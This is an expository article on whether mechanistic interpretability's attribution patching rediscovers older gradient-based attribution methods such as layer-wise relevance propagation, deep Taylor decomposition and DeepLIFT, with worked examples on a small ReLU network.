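# Did mechanistic interpretability rediscover gradient-based attribution?

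## What are the two research traditions, and what would count as rediscovery?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Attribution researchers start from a prediction and try to work out which parts of the input produced it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which internal parts of the network compute that prediction. Since 2023, mechanistic researchers have relied heavily on scores built from gradients, which attribution researchers have used since about 2010. How much of the newer work repeats the older depends partly on whether the formulas match and partly on whether the newer researchers had read the earlier work.

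### Inputs and mechanisms

Attribution methods were developed mainly for image classifiers. If a network labels a photograph "dog", an attribution method scores each pixel, producing a heat map, or saliency map, of the regions that mattered. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the "dog" output changes as one pixel changes. In 2015 Sebastian Bach, Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output value backward through the network and divides it among the units of each layer by fixed rules. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes gradient-based saliency as the dominant interpretability method in computer vision at the time, and language researchers occasionally applied it to text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues,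 2024) lists studies that cast doubt on attribution, finding that popular methods disagreed with one another or barely responded to changes in the model.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on image networks by researchers at OpenAI. He has since confirmed that he wanted a name to separate this work from saliency. The researchers aimed to recover the algorithm inside a network, much as a programmer might reverse engineer a compiled program to recover its source code. The usual result is a circuit, a subgraph of the network claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. In 2021 the researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals and supports causal claims by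 intervening on them. Saliency maps don't qualify because they show which inputs matter but not the computation between input and output. But Barez and colleagues add that attribution methods also work on internal representations, and that when used this way they begin to overlap with mechanistic methods.

Publication habits separate the two traditions better than geography does. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many academics who studied language models never saw it. The research does not divide between Berlin and San Francisco. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along a path, came from Google. Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle, at the University of Amsterdam, worked with Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel on a circuit-finding method that uses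 it.

### Gradients and the first-order estimate

An activation is the value that a unit or component of a network takes on a given input. It may be a single number or a vector of several hundred numbers. Let $m$ be a number that a researcher computes from the network's output, and let $a$ be an activation inside the network. For each entry of $a$, the gradient $\nabla m(a)$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes when that entry changes slightly and everything that does not depend on it stays fixed.

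A first-order Taylor expansion uses these slopes to guess what $m$ would be if the activation had a different value $a'$:

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + \nabla m(a)\cdot(a' - a).$$

The estimate is exact when $m$ is linear in $a$. Otherwise, it usually gets worse as the step gets longer. For example, $m(a)=a^2$ has a slope of 6 at $a=3$. For a step to 3.1, the estimate is 9.6 and the true value is 9.61. For a step to 0, the estimate is −9 and the true value is 0. An estimate that is accurate for small changes can therefore be badly wrong about the effect of removing something entirely.

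Gradients are attractive because they take little compute. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then works from the output toward the input and computes the gradient of $m$ with respect to every activation at once, using roughly twice the compute of a forward pass. Ferrando and colleagues introduce gradient-based attribution through this same expansion. The best-known simple form of gradient-based attribution, gradient times input, multiplies each input by its gradient.

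### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. They break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, layer $\ell$ does two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

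Since each component only adds to the state, the final state is the sum of the starting vector and all the components' outputs. A last matrix converts that state into logits, one unnormalized score for each possible next token.

The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head's attention pattern is a table of weights $A_{ij}$ that determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$, then applying a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} h_j$, where $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed after training. This output is a linear function of the residual stream when the pattern is held constant, because all the nonlinearity is in the pattern.

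An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Layer normalization, which in current models comes before each attention and MLP block, subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a fixed scale and shift. The division makes normalization nonlinear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that treating $\sigma$ as a constant makes normalization a linear map plus a constant.

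### Activation patching on one sentence

In the standard test case for circuit research, a model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

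Activation patching finds the components responsible for that preference by swapping values between two runs of the model. The original run uses the sentence above, and the counterfactual run uses a matched sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the answer is "John".

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
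2. Run it on the counterfactual sentence and save every activation.
3. Pick one activation, for instance one head's output at the last token. Run the original sentence again, overwrite that activation with its saved counterfactual value, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference. Its change from step 1 is the effect of the patch.
5. Go back to step 3 with the next activation.

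Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the original run and −3 in the counterfactual run. If patching one head brings it down to 1, that head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the two runs. The logit difference equals the difference in log-probability between the names, and Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference.

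The choice of counterfactual prompt affects the result even more. If both prompts call for a name as the next word, a component that detects this behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch traces only the difference between two prompts. Changing the names shows where the model represents names, which is different information from what swapping their positions would give.

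The direction of patching also matters. One can instead insert original values into the counterfactual run, as Nanda does in his worked example, and see which of them restore the answer "Mary". If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, overwriting one of them in the original run has no effect, but restoring either one in the counterfactual run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, overwriting one removes the answer, and restoring only one fails to bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat overwriting as a test of whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring as a test of whether it is sufficient. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a circuit of 26 heads that find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the remaining one to the output. The circuit includes backup heads that take over the copying only when the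 usual heads are disabled.

### Why patching invites a shortcut

Steps 1 and 2 take one forward pass each, but step 3 takes a new one for every activation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and the example sentence has 14 tokens, so patching each head at each position takes 2,016 passes, which would take an afternoon at most. Patching the model's 36,864 neurons in the same way would take about half a million passes. Connections between heads are more numerous than the heads themselves. There are 9,504 ways to pair a head with a head in a later layer, and three times that many if one separates the later head's queries, keys and values. These counts are for a single pair of sentences, and GPT-2 small was already a small model in 2022.

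Patching changes an activation from one value to another, and a Taylor expansion uses the gradient to estimate the effect of that change. The two values come from the two runs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Nanda called this estimate attribution patching. He calculated that for GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and a 100-token prompt, it replaces 120,000 forward passes with the equivalent of roughly four, reducing the computation about 30,000-fold.

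### Four tests of rediscovery

Names are a poor guide to whether two methods are the same. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Four tests are more reliable than names for deciding whether one method is a rediscovery of another.

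One test for rediscovery is whether the two methods share a formula. They do if, in the same notation, one turns into the other when we replace a pixel with an internal activation, or zero with a counterfactual value. This test is a little too easy to pass, because most gradient scores are first-order expansions of something and so are guaranteed to look somewhat alike. The important question is whether any difference remains after the substitution.

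One criterion for rediscovery is that both methods estimate the same quantity, since formulas that look identical can have different targets. Anyone can measure the target of activation patching by running the network again, but its value depends on what replaces the original activations. Wang and colleagues found that overwriting attention heads with zeros gave noisy results, and used average activations from sentences with unrelated names instead. An attribution score measured against a black image and a patching score measured against a sentence about Mary may therefore estimate different quantities, even if they share the same arithmetic.

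If circuit researchers ran into the same failure as attribution researchers and adopted the same repair, that is better evidence that their methods are the same than a shared formula alone. One such failure is saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is near zero even for an input that matters a great deal. Saturation was one of the reasons for developing integrated gradients. Circuit researchers who didn't know the older work would have been at a disadvantage here, because the repair was already in print.

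Rediscovery in the strict sense requires that the later researcher derived the method independently. A researcher who takes a method from an earlier paper and cites it has reused it. Reference lists are the main evidence of independence, but they are imperfect because researchers sometimes leave out work they know about.

A method can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it applies an earlier method's formula to a new target and cites the earlier work, it is an application. A full rediscovery would have the same formula, target and failures as the earlier method, without citing it.

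### The answers people give

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that current work often reinvents the methods of earlier language-model research and rediscovers its findings, and they collect public complaints to that effect from 2023 and 2024. One complaint was about probing, which means training a small classifier to read information out of activations, and another was about the geometry of representations. Neither concerned gradient scores, so anyone who accuses attribution patching of reinvention needs separate evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that the name "mechanistic interpretability" was coined to distinguish the field from saliency research, but that the field has since returned to gradient-based attribution, which is awkward for anyone who denies the charge.

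Others see a new use of a known tool. Nanda acknowledged an existing body of work on attributing a model's output to its internals and named integrated gradients as his favourite method. He said he had not come across anyone using such methods to approximate the small counterfactual changes of patching. Ferrando and colleagues cite gradient scores for intermediate components from as early as 2018, so whatever is new must lie in pairing two prompts and using gradients to approximate patching.

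The remaining answer is parallel development. Almost anyone who knows calculus would try a first-order expansion when the effect of a small change takes a lot of computation to find, so two communities can both try it without either one copying or being careless. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for scoring inputs, training data and model components developed separately around the same three techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. They class gradient times input and attribution patching together as first-order gradient methods. They also report the opposing view that the fields benefited from developing separately, each with its own purposes and standards of comparison. But their categories are broad, and the first-order class also includes half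 a dozen distinct image-saliency methods, so two methods can both belong to it without sharing a formula.

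## How did relevance propagation and Taylor expansion explain a network's output?

A comparison with attribution patching has to start from the older methods' exact formulas, which are short enough to work through by hand on a network with two inputs and two hidden units.

### From the gradient to gradient times input

In 2010 David Baehrens, Klaus-Robert Müller and colleagues explained a classifier's individual decisions by taking the gradient of its output at the input being classified. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman later did the same for deep image networks and called the result a saliency map. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues objected that this is only sensitivity analysis, which doesn't explain why the output has a particular value.

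Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. An investor's capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with $x_1$ = \$100,000 and $x_2$ = \$1,000. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment produced \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second only \$10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these two amounts:

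$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is gradient times input, the first-order estimate of how much the output $y$ would fall if $x_i$ went to zero. Accounts differ on who introduced it. Montavon and colleagues credit Simonyan's group with multiplying the gradient by the data point. Ancona and colleagues describe Simonyan's maps as absolute values of the gradient, and credit the product to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016).

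The small network uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

For the input (2, 1), $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 3$ and $y = 5$. Both units are on, so near this input the network computes $2(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, and gradient times input gives 6 and −1, which add up to the output.

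Rerunning the network tests these estimates. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, as its score of −1 predicts. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, a fall of 4 rather than the 6 its score predicts. The estimate is too high because $h_1$ switches off before $x_1$ reaches zero, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect that change.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

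In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to divide the classifier's output value among the pixels. They rejected the gradient at the input as an explanation, arguing that it has no direct relationship to the output value and need not point toward the nearest input that would be classified differently.

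Their method, LRP, starts at the output and works backward one layer at a time. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $b_j$ a constant called the bias. In the forward pass unit $j$ receives the total

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

and applies its nonlinear function to it. In the backward pass, the basic propagation rule divides the relevance $R_j$ of unit $j$ among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to that total:

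$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

On the small network the calculation goes like this:

1. The output's relevance is its value, 5.
2. Of that 5, $h_1$ contributed 2 × 1 = 2 and $h_2$ contributed 3. Their relevances are therefore 2 and 3.
3. The total arriving at $h_1$ was 2 − 1 = 1. Input $x_1$ supplied 2/1 of it and $x_2$ supplied −1/1, so the relevance of 2 divides into 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$.
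4. The total arriving at $h_2$ was 2 + 1 = 3. Its relevance of 3 divides into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.
5. Adding up, $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets −1.

The relevances sum to 5 at every layer. Bach and colleagues called this conservation and made it the defining constraint of LRP. With biases, conservation holds only approximately, because the inputs of unit $j$ together receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$ and the bias absorbs the rest.

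Conservation is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues point out that giving every pixel an equal share of the output would satisfy it, and so would giving the whole output to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this, defining LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet. Their basic rule was one choice among several.

### Why the two methods agree

The basic rule and gradient times input both gave 6 and −1, and they would have matched with other numbers too. Bach and colleagues had written that LRP is "different from a Taylor series or partial derivatives", partly because it doesn't require differentiable functions. Ten months later, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic rule is gradient times input for ReLU networks. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) then gave a short proof by induction in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.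 Müller had also co-written the original LRP paper.

The claim is that every unit in every layer has relevance $R_i = a_i\,\partial y/\partial a_i$. At the output this is trivially true, since $R_y = y$ and the gradient of $y$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for all units $j$ of some layer, and put it into the basic rule for the layer below:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

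The ratio $a_j/z_j$ is 1 when a ReLU is on, because $a_j = z_j$, and 0 when it is off, because $a_j = 0$. These are also the slopes of the ReLU in the two cases, so the sum is the chain rule for $\partial y/\partial a_i$. Therefore $R_i = a_i\,\partial y/\partial a_i$, and the claim holds one layer further down. Repeating the step extends the claim to the input.

The proof requires that the denominator include the bias and nothing else, that the explained output be a score such as a logit rather than the probability computed from it, and that every nonlinearity be a ReLU or behave like one. Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, also qualifies. The result covers hidden units as well as inputs, so in 2016 these proofs already contained the formula for scoring an internal activation, although their purpose was to explain pixels.

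Ancona and colleagues extended the proof to other nonlinear functions and showed where the equality fails. If a unit applies a function $f$, the basic rule still equals a backward pass times the input, but the pass uses $f(z)/z$ instead of the slope $f'(z)$. For tanh, which levels off at 1, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = 3$ the ratio is 0.33, while the slope there is only 0.01. LRP therefore passes relevance through a saturated tanh unit that almost completely blocks the gradient.

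The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio of its output to its input becomes very large near zero. At $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful heat maps for networks of sigmoid units because it assigned most of the relevance to a few pixels. The difference is mild for the GELU, a smoothed ReLU used in GPT-2's neurons. At $z = 1$ its ratio is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08. The proof does not cover multiplying two activations together, as attention does.

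### What the other rules change

LRP's basic rule adds little to gradient times input for the ReLU networks that dominated image recognition at the time. The differences between the two methods come from LRP's other propagation rules.

Bach and colleagues noticed that the basic rule divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero. Their epsilon rule adds a constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

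Shrikumar and colleagues observed that gradient times input gives the exact result for $\varepsilon \to 0$ without any division, so in a ReLU network the instability comes from how the scores are computed, not from the scores themselves. A larger $\varepsilon$ changes the scores. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the small network, the output unit passes on 5/6 of its relevance, $h_2$ passes on 3/4 and $h_1$ only half. The loss is largest at $h_1$, where the two inputs nearly cancel. The relevance that reaches the inputs through such a unit is a difference between two larger numbers, so damping it tends to make a heat map less noisy.

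The alpha-beta rule, also from Bach and colleagues, handles positive and negative contributions separately, giving them weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only inputs that pushed a unit up receive any of its relevance. The gamma rule, from a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and colleagues, goes part of the way. Leaving biases aside, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j,$$

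where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$, provided the activations are not negative.

Applied to both layers of the small network, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (= gradient times input) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.92 | −0.21 | 2.71 |
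| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the four rules conserve relevance, but they disagree on whether $x_2$ counts for or against the output. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowered the output by 4, and setting $x_2$ to zero raised it by 1. The basic rule is right about $x_2$ but too high for $x_1$, while the alpha-beta rule matches $x_1 $ but gets the sign of $x_2$ wrong. These mismatches don't refute the rules, since none was designed to predict the effect of removing an input, but the choice of rule matters to anyone who wants to use one to approximate patching.

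In practice, researchers used different rules for different layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explained classifiers of tissue images with the epsilon rule ($\varepsilon = 1$) in the last, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below it.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

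Montavon and colleagues admitted that the choice among rules had been mainly heuristic, and tried to derive the rules from Taylor expansion. The most direct way is to expand the whole network once, around a root point $\tilde{x}$ where the output is zero:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = 0.$$

Each term of the sum is the score of one pixel. If $f$ detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is then nonzero only at the building's pixels.

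Such a point is hard to find in a deep network. Searching for the nearest root is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues had already warned that a nearby root can look identical to the original image, since tiny pixel changes can flip a classifier's decision, and the difference between the two images then explains nothing. Another option is to move in a straight line toward a picture of another class, but the images along that line don't look like natural photographs.

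Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the one difficult expansion with many easy ones. It treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the activations in the layer below, and expands that function around a root point chosen for that unit alone. For a ReLU unit the roots lie on the boundary where $z_j = 0$. To pick one, start at the actual activations $a$ and move in some direction $v$ until $z_j$ reaches zero. Substituting that point into the expansion gives

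$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}\,v_{i'}}\,R_j,$$

so every choice of direction yields a propagation rule, and the direction may differ from one unit $j$ to the next.

The shortest path to the boundary follows the unit's own weights. Setting $v_i = w_{ij}$ divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which Montavon and colleagues called the $w^2$-rule. In the small network, the root is then (1.5, 1.5) for $h_1$ and (0.5, −0.5) for $h_2$. The expansion at $h_1$ gives each input a score of 1 and the expansion at $h_2$ gives each 1.5, so each input's total is 2.5. Neither point is a root of the whole network, which outputs 3 at the first and 2 at the second. A single expansion of the whole network needs a point where $y$ itself is zero. The nearest such point to (2, 1) is the origin, and expanding there, with the gradient taken from the input's side, again gives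 scores of 6 and −1.

Montavon and colleagues chose directions according to the values the inputs can take. The $w^2$-rule suits inputs that can take any value. ReLU activations are never negative, so a root with negative activations could never occur in the network. For layers with ReLU activations as inputs, they moved only the activations with positive weights. This gives the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, called the $z^+$-rule in this derivation. For $h_1$ the root is now (1, 1). Only $x_1$ has moved, so it receives all of the unit's relevance. They derived another rule for pixels, whose values have a minimum and a maximum.

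This works for one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a unit's relevance depends on everything above it as well as the activations below. Montavon and colleagues approximated this relevance as the unit's activation times a positive factor, arguing that the factor changes little with the activations below and can be treated as constant. The factor then cancels from the formula, so the rules for one layer apply throughout the network.

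They tested deep Taylor decomposition on pairs of handwritten digits, with a network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9. Squared gradients put much of the relevance on the empty border of the image. A single Taylor expansion at the nearest root lost a large part of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition lost none. That result partly reflects the algebra, because the rules guarantee conservation and positive scores whatever the network has learned. A method that allows only positive scores also cannot show evidence against a class. Ancona and colleagues found such evidence in digit images, where removing pixels with negative scores raised the output.

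Kindermans and colleagues interpreted the basic rule, too, as a deep Taylor rule whose root is always zero. They argued that using this root means assuming the whole input is signal, with no noise. When they added noise to digit images, the basic rule's heat maps got worse, while plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. They suggested learning the direction $v$ from data instead, so that it would follow the variation that matters for the task.

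### The dispute over root points

A first-order expansion is exact for a ReLU network only within a linear region, a connected set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, asked whether the root points stay inside this region. They proved that expanding layer by layer doesn't help, because the region allowed for a unit's root is never larger than the linear region of the network above it. This problem doesn't show up in a network with one hidden layer, because each hidden unit's relevance is linear wherever that unit is on. In a deeper network, the rules don't ensure that the root stays in the allowed region.

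Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a network of three layers with ten units each, using 1,000 random inputs. With each of the four rules they tried, some roots had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another linear region. Some roots produced the same network output as the input and so could not explain that output. The network was tiny and untrained, so the experiment doesn't measure how often roots fail in a real image classifier. But a single counterexample disproves a general guarantee, and the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

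Sixt and Landgraf also analyze the theory itself. If the root points stay fixed as the input moves a little, the recursive expansion reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root, which is again gradient times input when the root is zero. If the roots move with the input, each layer's scores depend on the gradient of the relevance above, which now includes the rate at which the root moves. The theory sets no limit on that rate, so a suitable choice of rate can produce any scores. They conclude that the decomposition either reduces to a plain gradient method or can justify any explanation.

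The argument had begun in 2020, when Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf showed that randomizing a network's last layer leaves some LRP heat maps unchanged. The $z^+$-rule multiplies matrices with only positive entries, and the product of many such matrices quickly approaches a fixed pattern. Only the overall brightness of that pattern can then vary, so the heat map for "cat" looks like the heat map for "dog".

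Sixt and Landgraf discuss two answers from defenders of LRP. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek tested the rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The heat maps picked out the object in question particularly well, and Arras and her colleagues suggested that the failure might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same kind, to 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heat maps. The map changed when they asked a different question, but looked the same when they used the rule to explain a wrong answer to the same question. They traced the success to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers, so the map could highlight the right object without depending on the answer.

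The other answer was to mix rules. Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues found in 2020 that maps do change with the class if the basic rule is used in the fully connected layers and the $z^+$-rule only in the convolutional ones. Sixt and Landgraf agree but add that the convolutional part of the map stays fixed and the upper layers only brighten or dim it on a coarse grid. They also complain that no principle determines the mixture. The 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues advises users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

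The criticism does not undermine the basic rule in ReLU networks. Kindermans and colleagues point out that such a network is exactly linear around any given input, and that gradient times input correctly decomposes that linear function without deep Taylor theory. Rules that depart from the gradient do lose their derivation. They may still work well, but experiments have to show that they do.

### DeepLIFT and the reference input

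A baseline of zero makes sense for a black background but is arbitrary for almost any other input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, made the baseline an explicit choice. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input being explained and on a reference input, and records every unit's activation in both runs. It then assigns each input feature a contribution so that the contributions add up to the difference in output, $\Delta y$.

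The calculation resembles an ordinary backward pass. For a linear step DeepLIFT uses the weight, as the gradient does. For a nonlinear unit, its Rescale rule uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input:

$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0},$$

where $z^0$ is the value in the reference run. These factors, called multipliers, combine by the chain rule, and each input's contribution is its combined multiplier times its own difference from the reference. If the two values of $z$ coincide, DeepLIFT uses the slope. With a zero reference, no biases and units that output 0 at 0, the multiplier becomes $f(z)/z$, and Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT then equals the basic LRP rule.

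The same small network outputs 5 for the input (2, 1) and 3 for the reference (1, 2). From the reference to the input, the total arriving at $h_1$ rises from −1 to 1 and the output of $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The total arriving at $h_2$ is 3 in both cases, so its multiplier is the slope, 1. The combined multiplier is 2 × ½ + 1 = 2 for $x_1$ and −2 × ½ + 1 = 0 for $x_2$. The inputs differ from the reference by 1 and −1, so their contributions are 2 and 0, which add up to the true difference of 2. Multiplying the gradient at (2, 1) by the same differences gives 3 and 1, a total of 4. This total is too large because the gradient uses the slope of $h_1$ at (2, 1), which is 1, although $h_1$ is off for half of the way between the two inputs.

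Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT for cases where the gradient fails more badly. Let $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1. The output is 1, but its gradient is zero because the ReLU is off. Setting either input alone to zero also leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there, much as backup heads hide the importance of the heads they replace. DeepLIFT compares the inputs with a reference of (0, 0) and attributes ½ of the output to each.

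Thresholds cause the opposite problem. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs almost nothing when $x$ is slightly above 10. Gradient times input, and therefore basic LRP, gives $x$ a score slightly above 10 and balances it with −10 for the bias. If $x$ falls just below 10, its score jumps to zero. DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives $x$ a score equal to the unit's output. In Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper, a network learned to recognize DNA sequences containing both of two short patterns. On the sequence shown in the paper, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns and gradient times input missed one.

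The results depend on the reference, and choosing one takes knowledge of the subject. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used a black image for digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over several shuffles.

DeepLIFT also fails in some cases. When a network computes the smaller of two numbers as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, with a zero reference, the Rescale rule credits only the smaller input, though both determine the answer. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Ancona and colleagues show that for the product $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the usual chain rule gives contributions that don't add up to the difference in output. The 2016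 version of DeepLIFT did include a formula for products, which splits the part that depends on both factors equally between them.

Ancona and colleagues also tested the methods against interventions by setting random groups of inputs to zero and checking how well the summed scores predicted the change in output. DeepLIFT agreed closely with integrated gradients, which needs many backward passes, except in a recurrent text network that multiplies activations. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change. No such method can be right for groups of every size unless the network behaves linearly, because one score per input cannot capture effects that two inputs have only in combination.

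## Were internal units and paths scored with gradients before circuit discovery?

Researchers began scoring hidden units with gradients in 1988, more than twenty years before gradients became a way of explaining individual classifications. Most of them worked in the United States, and the main European contributions used LRP. So circuit researchers can't claim the scoring of internal components as their own contribution, even though attribution researchers developed LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT mainly to score inputs. The table in which Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods by technique gives the opposite impression, because the only gradient-based scores it lists for components date from 2023.

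### Predicting what a deletion will do

The earliest work of this kind was on pruning, or deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Deleting a unit is an intervention, so a pruning criterion predicts an intervention's effect.

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this takes a pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the unit's output, with 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and used the derivative at 1 as an estimate:

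$$E_{\alpha_i=0} - E_{\alpha_i=1} \;\approx\; -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\Big|_{\alpha_i=1} = -a_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}.$$

The last step, which they didn't write out, is the chain rule. Apart from its sign, the result is activation times gradient, the hidden-unit version of gradient times input.

Mozer and Smolensky tried the estimate on small problems. In one, a single input determined the answer and three others were redundant or useless. Both the estimate and the true measure ranked the right input far above the others, but the estimate for it was 0.46 and the true value was 5.36. In another problem, one hidden unit handled a general rule and a second handled a single exception. Using the absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Using the usual squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which is the wrong order. The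 slope of the squared error approaches zero as the output approaches its target, so the cases that the network had learned best hardly counted. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem, called saturation, by measuring relevance with the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink.

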